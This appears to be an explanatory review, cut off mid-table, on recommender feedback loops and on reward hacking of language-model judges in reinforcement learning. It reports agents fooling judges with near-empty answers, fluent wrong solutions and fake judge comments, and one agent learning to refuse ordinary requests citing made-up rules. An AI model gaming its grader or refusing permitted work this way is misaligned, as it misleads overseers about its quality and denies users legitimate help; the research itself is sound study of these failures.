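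The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items rather than from a personal list. Items popular with everyone make up 40% of the personal list, the user's own most frequent choices another 40%, and unfamiliar items the rest. Barlacchi and colleagues tested adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%.

At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally had more diverse consumption. The effect was large under every recommender on Last.fm, while on Amazon it was mild and varied between recommenders. Under one recommender on Last.fm, SpectralCF, the gain came mainly from users spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played, rather than from discovering new ones.

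Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. Under SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Coffee, the most popular product, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%. User similarity more than doubled between zero and full adoption under three of the eight recommenders, but on Last.fm it never rose by more than about 15%.

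With the adoption rate held fixed, however, individual diversity fell throughout the two years, on both datasets and at every rate. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) had reported in an earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, that the loop increases individual diversity. In the 2026 paper they call such increases "illusory".

Invented numbers show how both results can hold at once. Let a higher score mean more diverse choices:

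| Adoption rate | Diversity at the start | Diversity after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40 |
| High | 60 | 50 |

Recommendations are associated with 10 more points of diversity in the last column alone, but reading along either row shows a loss of 10 points.

"Illusory" is too strong, though. Measuring what recommendations do to a person requires comparing high and low adoption after the same amount of time, and in that comparison they mostly help. The decline over time also has other causes. It occurred even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody picked from the recommender's list, so there it must come from the rule for users' own choices, which keeps offering them what they chose before. The decline was about as steep at high adoption rates as at low ones, so the simulation provides little evidence that recommendations speed it up.

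The way diversity is measured may account for part of the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate each user's Gini coefficient from all the choices in that user's history, counting only items the user has chosen at least once. If a customer buys coffee every week along with one product they have never bought before, the coefficient is 0 after one week, 0.17 after two and 0.41 after ten. By this measure the customer's diversity keeps falling, even though their habit never changes and includes something new every week.

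The simulation is better evidence that recommendations concentrate demand. On Amazon, higher adoption made concentration rise faster at first and made users more similar to each other. Both increases slowed over time, which Barlacchi and colleagues take as a sign that the system levels off rather than diverging. But neither measure can exceed 1, so both increases would eventually have to slow even if the loop kept reinforcing itself.

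### Films, songs and podcasts

Users of the film site MovieLens also rated a narrower range of films over time whether or not they took recommendations, but those who took them narrowed less. GroupLens (2014), the research group behind the site, divided each user's ratings into blocks of ten. It left out the first 15 ratings and the three months after them, to give users and the recommender time to adjust. It used detailed content tags to measure how similar the films were, and compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any.

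Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) propose an explanation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. Their simulated users don't know in advance how much they will like an item, so they judge it by similar items they have tried. A good experience makes similar items look better, so these users narrow their choices even without a recommender. Recommendations widened each user's choices but made the users more alike. Barlacchi and colleagues also found both effects when they compared adoption rates on Amazon.

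MovieLens users chose for themselves whether to take recommendations, and people who like variety may be more willing to take them. The main evidence that recommenders narrow choice has the same problem. Anderson and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users over 28 days in July 2019. Songs that users picked themselves were typically much more diverse than songs that Spotify picked for them. Users whose listening became more diverse over time also tended to move away from Spotify's picks.

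However, the songs counted as Spotify's picks included those from radio stations built around a single song and from themed playlists, which are meant to be coherent. A person might use them for background music and search for more varied songs at other times. The records don't show what the same person would have listened to without recommendations.

Holtz and colleagues dealt with this by randomising. For two weeks in April and May 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts using each person's music history. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country. The personalised shelf increased the number of podcasts streamed per person by 28.9%. It lowered individual diversity, measured across 13 podcast categories, by 11.5%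 and raised collective diversity by 6.0%.

This is strong evidence that personalised recommendations can narrow what an individual chooses. But the experiment had no feedback loop, because Spotify fixed the recommendations beforehand and hid the shelf once a user had streamed or followed any podcast. The effects also faded quickly after the two weeks, so the shelf may have changed what people listened to without changing their tastes.

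Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, but reduced collective diversity. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity could each explain the difference. The baselines also differ, because Lee and Hosanagar tested the introduction of a recommender, while both groups on Spotify had recommendations. People who had been choosing for themselves may converge when a recommender points them to the same products, but people who had all been looking at the same list of hits will spread out when each gets a personal list.

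### Experiments on feeds

The large experiments on social media mostly measured political attitudes rather than the variety of people's choices, so they offer only indirect evidence about narrowing. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

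Guess and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm is removed. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when one is introduced. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The effects, in standard deviations, depended on the direction of the switch:

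| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These effects are small. Among people who started with a chronological feed, for example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch.

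Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by whom people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. For people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in the chronological feed. If this explanation is right, a null result from switching an algorithm off, as on Facebook, doesn't show that the algorithm never had an effect. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen a chronological feed may also respond differently from others in ways that the study's demographic data don't capture.

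X's algorithm gave Democrats a slightly more balanced mix of political posts than the chronological feed did. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in their algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones. For Republicans and independents, the share was 54.2% in the algorithmic feed and 52.4% in the chronological one. Across all users, the algorithm also reduced posts from news organisations from 27% of the feed to 11%, and increased entertainment from 42% to 52%.

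In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments that varied how one-sided recommendations were for nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on people's attitudes. Participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes before the final survey, according to Penn CSSLab's summary, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is long enough to test whether a single session of slanted videos changes people's minds, but not whether months of them would.

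### Loops or people

The argument that feedback loops narrow what people choose has three steps, each with some evidence. Personalised recommendations make an individual's choices less varied, as the podcast experiment showed. A recommender that retrains on those choices makes users more alike than their tastes justify, as in Chaney's simulation. And some choices that people make under an algorithm's influence, such as whom to follow on X, keep affecting what they see even without the algorithm. If all three steps hold, small effects will probably build up over the years. But nobody has observed the whole sequence in the same group of real people, and the podcast experiment is evidence against the effects always persisting.

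One argument that people's own choices matter more than recommenders is that narrowing happens even without recommendations. MovieLens users who never took recommendations still narrowed their choices, and so did simulated users at zero adoption. Changing people's feeds for weeks or months has also had little or no measurable effect on how polarised they are, though Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment on X in which moving hostile political posts up or down did affect hostility between parties. But people's own choices may depend on the recommender. A user who follows an activist suggested by the algorithm has made a personal choice, but it would be misleading to attribute everything that follows from it to the user alone.

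The evidence suggests that the answer depends on what is measured. The diversity of each person's choices seems to decline over time with or without a recommender, and recommendations can speed up or slow down this decline, depending on the system and what it is compared with. There is stronger evidence that feedback loops concentrate choices on fewer items and make users more similar, since simulations with retraining repeatedly find both effects. However, the podcast experiment found that personalisation spread people's combined choices over more categories.

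### What short experiments miss and simulations assume

A short experiment could easily miss a slow feedback loop. If an algorithm shifted some attitude by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the shift would be 0.07 after seven weeks. The study of X could have missed a shift of that size, because it estimated the effect on political views to within about 0.08 either way for people who switched the algorithm on. If the shift continued at the same rate for two years, it would exceed one standard deviation. It might also stop after a month, and the short experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

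A longer experiment could still miss some effects. Platforms usually train one recommender on data from all their users. If retraining makes that recommender favour popular items, it does so for both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them won't reveal the change. An experiment that randomises individual users can therefore miss the effects on concentration and similarity that retraining produces in simulations. If the control group has used the platform for years, past recommendations may also have already changed what its members choose.

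Simulations can cover years of use and retrain the recommender as often as researchers like, but they depend on rules for how users behave. In Chaney's simulation, users' tastes never change. In Barlacchi's, users follow recommendations at a fixed rate regardless of quality, and make as many choices each day as the real customers and listeners did. Real users can leave the platform. On Spotify, Anderson and colleagues found that listeners with diverse tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave than listeners with narrow tastes who played as many songs. The average diversity of a platform's remaining users could therefore rise even if each user's own diversity falls.

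Simulation studies are also hard to compare. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed 15 simulations of recommenders and other online systems and found very little consistency in their measures. Those that studied filter bubbles each defined the term differently. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that varied methods and incomplete reporting make the results hard to generalise, and that simulations should meet the same standards as experiments.

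A more decisive test would divide a platform's users into separate populations, each with its own recommender, and run for a year or more. Some recommenders would retrain on their own users' choices, and the others would stay frozen. This would be expensive, and the frozen recommenders would become outdated as new items arrived. A similar comparison is much easier with judged agents. Researchers can start two training runs from the same agent and judge, freeze the judge in one run and retrain it in the other, and follow both to the end.

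## Training an agent against a fixed judge

In the comparison's frozen-judge runs, anything that goes wrong must come from what the agent learns to write, so these runs are the baseline for measuring what an adaptive judge adds. Even with a fixed judge, some agents stopped attempting the task and still received top scores.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score for an answer into three parts:

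$$r_{\text{judge}} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Training pushes up the total, regardless of which term increases. Reward hacking means that $B$ rises while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

An early study of this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), trained reward models on labels from a fixed "gold" model that stood in for people. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold model's score for the agent first rose roughly with the square root of the agent's statistical distance from its starting policy, then declined.

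### Answers with almost nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest failure, which was discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and replied yes or no. The agent's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), with openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and no solution after them. The judge consistently accepted these answers.

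Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty answers, including a single colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. They measured each judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. They also checked how well the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted | Agreement with people |
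|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 0.80 |

The larger Qwen judge agreed with people better than the smaller one, but it accepted near-empty answers five times as often. This did not show up in the agreement test because the answers in that test were real attempts at the questions. Asking the large judge to reason before voting, and taking the majority of five votes, helped on some question sets but raised its false-positive rate on grade-school maths from 88% to 96%. Training a judge on 20,000 extra examples of bare opening sentences, all labelled wrong, worked better. Its false-positive rate on the ten test answers was close to zero, but developers must know what kind of answer to guard against to use this method.

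A flaw in the judge matters only if the agent finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw an agent would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure. In their runs, with 256 answers per training step, it is

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $p$ is the share of the agent's answers that already have the flawed form and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that form. Suppose 4% of answers consist of one stock phrase, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, and 0.3% consist of another, which it accepts 90% of the time. The first phrase earns about six rewards per step and the second less than one, so the first should take over even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

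Lyu and colleagues' agent, a small Qwen model, wrote near-empty answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so the researchers mixed 14 forms of them into its earlier training data in varying amounts. The agent then exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The form with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the form with the highest false-positive rate did so in only six. The runs without the added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the study is better evidence about which flaw an agent exploits than about how often exploitation happens.

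All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Training compares each of the agent's answers with seven others, and on a hard problem, a non-answer that the judge accepts may be the only one of the eight to receive a reward. Its advantage is then about +2.5 by Lyu and colleagues' formula. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about +0.5.

A more accurate judge isn't always safer. One verifier classified the agent's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted the bare phrase "Thought process:" as an answer on 61% of problems, while the original model did so on 37%. When the same starting agents were trained on hard problems, they learned to exploit the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

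### Convincing wrong solutions

Agents can also fool a judge with answers that look like real work. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. The judge saw the problem and the agent's solution, but no reference answer. The agent's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 agent-judge pairings, using eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

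An answer counted as accepted if its score passed a cut-off that 80% of correct answers had passed before training. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy on 200 problems the agents never trained on did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. The best average gain was 3.7 points, about one standard error, and was the highest of more than 20 measurements taken during training. The table shows some of the pairings and a control that rewarded correct answers.

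| Source of reward | Agent | Answers accepted, before and after 150 steps | Held-out accuracy, before and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Correct answers | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
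| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

In the control, which rewarded correct answers, the 1.5B agent's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on a larger test of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). This agent could learn from the training recipe, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the reward. The 0.5B agent gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). It may have learned nothing even from a perfect reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. Its losses can be, because the same recipe left its accuracy at about 32% when the reward was correct, while training with the weakest judges lowered it to 9% and 2%.

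A developer watching the training run could easily have missed the problem. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the answers the agent wrote during training became more accurate, at least for a while. The agent chose words partly at random in those answers, which caused mistakes that it avoids when it always picks the most probable word. Wang checked four of these 11 pairings and found that training had mostly reduced the randomness. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 1.5B agent's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random choices but by only 3.5 without them, too little to distinguish from no change. The same thing happened early in the control runs, so it isn't a symptom of reward hacking.

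Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The agent worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang's study classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. Unlike the near-empty answers, these share no phrase that a filter could catch.

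### How deep and how fast

Wang measured separately how far each judge's standards gave way and how quickly. Suppose a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% near the end. The rate has risen by 59 of a possible 73 points, so the depth of the failure is about 0.81. Speed is the number of training steps before this measure reaches 0.3. Judge quality, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. For the 0.5B agent, the results were:

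| Judge | Quality | Steps to reach 0.3 | Depth over steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |

Better judges failed less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between quality and depth over all 12 pairings (interval −0.94 to −0.14). They also tended to fail later, but the interval for that correlation, 0.51, included zero. Six of the seven judges in the table reached 0.3 within ten steps of one another, despite clear differences in quality.

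This is probably because the start of exploitation and its eventual extent depend on different things. Exploitation can start if the agent already writes, fairly often, just one kind of wrong answer that the judge overrates, and even a good judge overrates a few kinds. How far the failure can go depends on how many kinds of wrong answer the judge can recognise, which is close to what the quality score measures. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their runs, the step at which exploitation began had a rank correlation of −0.84 with exposure, which includes the agent's habits, but only −0.43 with the judge's false-positive rate alone.

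Others have suggested that the difference in ability between agent and judge is what matters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem gets worse when the judge is the weaker of the two. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this idea, and both went against it. In one, the 0.5B agent had a judge six times its size and the 1.5B agent had a judge five times its size. The smaller agent fooled its judge several times sooner, even though that judge was relatively stronger. But only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its agent, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the agent did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the agents they grade.

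Wang's judges also answered in a single word, without reasoning, and none had been specially trained for judging.

### Similar test scores, opposite results

Liu and colleagues tested what reasoning and special training add to judges that score answers from 0 to 9. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of these had learned by copying the reference judge's written reasoning.

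Liu and colleagues first compared each small judge with the reference judge in a static test of 738 answers, measuring agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect. They then trained agents against the small judges and used the reference judge to score the results.

| Small judge | Agreement on the static test | Reference judge's scores for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Improved at first, then fell |
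| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria from the reference judge | 89.7 | Much the same failure |
| 8B, own reasoning, not copied | 86.0 | Much the same failure |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Anyone choosing by static scores would have picked the wrong judge. The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement of the five, but agents trained against it did badly under the reference judge, while agents trained against the 4B judge, which had the lowest agreement, did well. Every small judge ended up giving very high scores to the agents trained against it.

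The static test measures how often a judge is right about ordinary answers, but training can find unusual answers that the judge gets wrong. Suppose one answer in 10,000 belongs to a kind that the judge always overrates. A test of 738 answers would have a 7% chance of including one. Liu and colleagues trained their agents for up to 1,200 steps in batches of 1,024. At the same rate, an agent would write more than 100 such answers in a full run, and training raises the rate because these answers score well.

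The high scores in the last two rows were misleading too. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a Llama agent trained against the 4B judge. In all of them, the agent refused an ordinary request, cited rules it had made up, and added text that presented the refusal as the right response. The reference judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

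A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, played no part in the training but did no better. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, it preferred the Llama agent's answers to those of a standard Google model about 90% of the time. This score placed the agent, built on a small 2024 model, above Gemini 2.5, then one of Google's best models. On the benchmark's harder questions, the agent scored 39%, but a similar agent trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86%. The agents built on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

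The small judges that learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning probably also copied its weaknesses, so an agent that learned to exploit one of them could also exploit the reference judge. The judges that learned only to predict scores had flaws of their own, and the reference judge gave low scores to agents that exploited them. If this explanation is right, the agents that appear to succeed in the table and those that appear to fail are all exploiting the judge they were trained against, and their results differ only in whether the final evaluator shares that judge's weakness.

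The 8B judge in the last row wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before giving a score. A version trained on reasoning of about 43 tokens agreed less with the reference judge and led to more severe reward hacking.

### Larger models

Liu and colleagues' agents had at most 8 billion parameters, and Lyu's and Wang's had at most 1.5 billion. Small agents may get little reward from trying to solve a hard task, in which case training would favor exploiting the judge more than it would for a stronger model. They may also miss exploits that a stronger model would find.

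Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a more capable agent, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Unlike Wang's agents, this one clearly improved at first. Its accuracy on held-out problems started slightly below the judge's own 67% and peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for an agent rewarded for correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward from the judge kept rising.

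The agent had begun to add comments to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, the agent learned to exploit it sooner. Adding a critic, the same model rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy to about 75%.

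Laboratories have also looked for signs of grader gaming in their largest training runs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined several stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, before any safety training. They made two copies of the model at each stage and trained them further on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded a certain coding style and that the company's leadership, the user or a law favoured the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies used the first style, so if the first copy used it in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points.

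This gap tended to grow as the original training run went on, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed small. The same method also worked on honesty. In tests where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a record, the late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded or graded as capability training progressed. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company was fixing or removing training environments that reward bad behaviour.

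These reports don't isolate the effect of a fixed language-model judge, and following a grader's preferences isn't the same as exploiting its mistakes. But they suggest a limit to what we can learn from small models. The agents in Lyu and colleagues' study could exploit a flaw only after producing, by chance, an answer that benefited from it. A model that reasons about its grader might work out what the grader would miss, so counting such answers in its past output could underestimate the risk.

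### A narrower output from an unchanged evaluator

An agent's answers can grow more alike even when the judge never changes, just as Chaney's simulated users did although their tastes stayed fixed. In the runs by Zhao, Liu and Kenton, the agent ended up giving the same kind of answer to very different questions.

The agent's narrowing can go further than a recommender's, for two reasons. A recommender has to choose from existing items, few of which were made to exploit one particular user's weaknesses, whereas an agent writes its own answers and can fit them to the judge. People also get bored, which limits how long the same item can succeed, but a fixed judge that scores each answer separately gives the thousandth made-up refusal the same score as the first.

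The training method also doesn't push the agent back towards variety. Once all eight answers to a question use the same trick and earn the same score, every advantage is zero, so the scores give no signal for changing the agent. Another trick can still replace the first if the judge accepts it more often. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second kind of near-empty answer overtook the first in this way, even though it had been much rarer at the start.

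However, narrowing is not a reliable sign of reward hacking. Wang's agents came to give less varied answers to any one question even when the reward was correct, and the wrong solutions that fooled the judges took different forms. Similar answers to unrelated questions are a stronger warning, but only a check against correct answers can show whether the agent is improving.

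## Retraining the judge on the agent's output

An obvious remedy for an agent that exploits a fixed judge is to keep retraining the judge on the agent's latest output. This can correct the judge's errors only if the process includes some way to detect them, because new answers don't come with correct verdicts. Designs differ mainly in where they get the new information needed to do this.

| Design | What changes | Source of new information |
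|---|---|---|
| Refitted reward model | The judge's weights, after each round of agent training | People, or a larger model, comparing the agent's new answers |
| Self-judging | The judge's weights, at every step, because the agent has the same ones | Nothing outside the model |
| Rewritten criteria | The judge's instructions and scoring rules, every few steps | Another model that reads the agent's answers |
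| Adversarial judge | The judge's weights, in alternation with the agent's | Reference answers that the agent did not write |

### New labels every round

A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number instead of words. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers and then use its scores to train the agent. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this procedure for four rounds. Each round went as follows:

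1. The agent, a small model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, with only 70 million parameters, to predict those choices.
4. The agent trained for 6,000 steps to raise the new model's scores, minus a small penalty for moving away from its starting policy.

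In the third step, the reward model gives the two answers scores $R(y_0)$ and $R(y_1)$, and the predicted probability that $y_0$ is the better one is

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(y_1)-R(y_0)}}$$

If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the prediction is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the gold model's choices as closely as possible.

The new pairs matter because a trained agent no longer writes the kind of answers that the old reward model learned from. Wolf and colleagues measured the agent's distance from its starting policy by comparing the probabilities that the two gave to the agent's answers, in logarithmic units called nats. In the first round, the gold model's score for the agent fell below zero once the distance exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances if the agent had restarted from the original policy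 in every round.

The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds, a sample from all rounds, or the latest round only | Keeping everything was clearly best, and the sample was slightly better than the latest round |
| Reward model | The latest one, or a combination of all of them | Little difference with 70 million parameters, but some combinations came close to the best result with 160 million |
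| Starting policy | The original one, the latest one, or a blend | The original was the most reliable |

Keeping all the data also gives the judge more training pairs, about 4,000 by the fourth round instead of 1,000. A judge trained on a constant-size sample from every round did only slightly better than one trained on the latest round alone. Most of the advantage of keeping all the data therefore probably came from the larger number of labels, and little from including earlier mistakes.

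Retraining the judge does not repair the agent. When each round continued from the previous round's agent, the agent went wrong again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its answers less varied, so a better reward model had few distinct answers to compare. Starting from a blend of policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem but discards what the agent has learned.

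Gains shrank after about three rounds of retraining, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever options the researchers chose. In every round, the retrained model's scores were distributed much like the gold model's while the agent's answers were similar to the new training pairs. The two distributions matched less closely once the answers had moved further from those pairs. Retraining more often might reduce this mismatch, but it would also require new labels more often.

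In every round, the labels came from the gold model, which stayed outside the loop: it never changed, and the agent never trained on its scores. The experiment also used the gold model to measure success, so it can't show what happens when the labeller is wrong. For example, retraining a small judge on the verdicts of Liu and colleagues' reference judge would only have taught the small judge to reward made-up refusals too.

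### A judge that shares the agent's weights

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses no outside labeller. In its main experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters writes six solutions to a grade-school maths problem. The same model, with its current weights, then reads each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes".

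At first, this raised accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training on correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using the version that changed with the agent. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so the model can supply a useful reward before it can solve the problems reliably.

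When they trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and increasingly unrelated to the problems. Some contained assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and others repeated the final answer many times.

A panel of judges didn't prevent the collapse. The panel consisted of the agent itself and three frozen models from other families, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities. With this kind of average, a single confident "No" greatly lowers the reward. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. Even so, the agent found patterns of reasoning that most of the panel accepted, and accuracy declined as before.

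Giving the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems did help. Accuracy remained stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. Rentschler and Roberts think these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The form of the reward may be another reason why so few were enough. Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution from 90% to 99%, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge is given the correct answer, it might put the probability of "Yes" for the same solution at 0.1%, which makes the reward about 6.9 lower than for a correct solution. The loss on one such problem offsets the gain on about 70 others. The method subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these differences in size carry over to training. If the reward had been 0 or 1, or had been divided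 by the standard deviation, 1% might not have been enough.

The study doesn't establish that sharing weights caused the collapse. Accuracy also began to fall under two frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, after an initial rise. The long runs did not include a frozen copy of the agent as the only judge, which would have isolated the effect of sharing weights. The evidence is stronger that a self-judging model lacks a way to correct itself, because nothing in the loop distinguishes solutions that deserve a "Yes" from those that receive one by mistake.

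### Rewriting the scoring criteria

For tasks such as writing fiction, a judge often scores answers against a written list of criteria. As the agent learns to satisfy the list, its answers can start to receive similar scores or exploit the list's wording. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems in *EvoRS* by revising the whole scoring system during training.

Every five training steps, a separate designer model reads a sample of the agent's recent answers, along with a record of how each part of the scoring system rated them. It looks for the main fault in the scores and proposes several limited changes to the criteria, to how the judge applies them, or to how the program combines several scores into one reward. The program then rescores the same answers under the current system and under each proposal. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault without disturbing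 scores that were already sound. If no proposal is an improvement, the program keeps the current system.

Changing the criteria may not be enough if the judge still gives one overall score. Suppose the agent has started inventing statistics, and the designer adds a criterion about supporting evidence. An otherwise polished answer with invented statistics may still lose very little. A separate deduction for unsupported statistics would lower its score much more.

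Li and colleagues trained a Qwen agent with 4 billion parameters on writing and roleplay. Three large language models that took no part in training scored its answers out of 100. The researchers also counted the answers that contained a known reward hack from a list they had drawn up before comparing methods and hidden from the designer.

| Scoring during training | Writing quality | Writing answers with known hacks | Roleplay quality | Roleplay answers with known hacks |
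|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed list of criteria | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed criteria for each request | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
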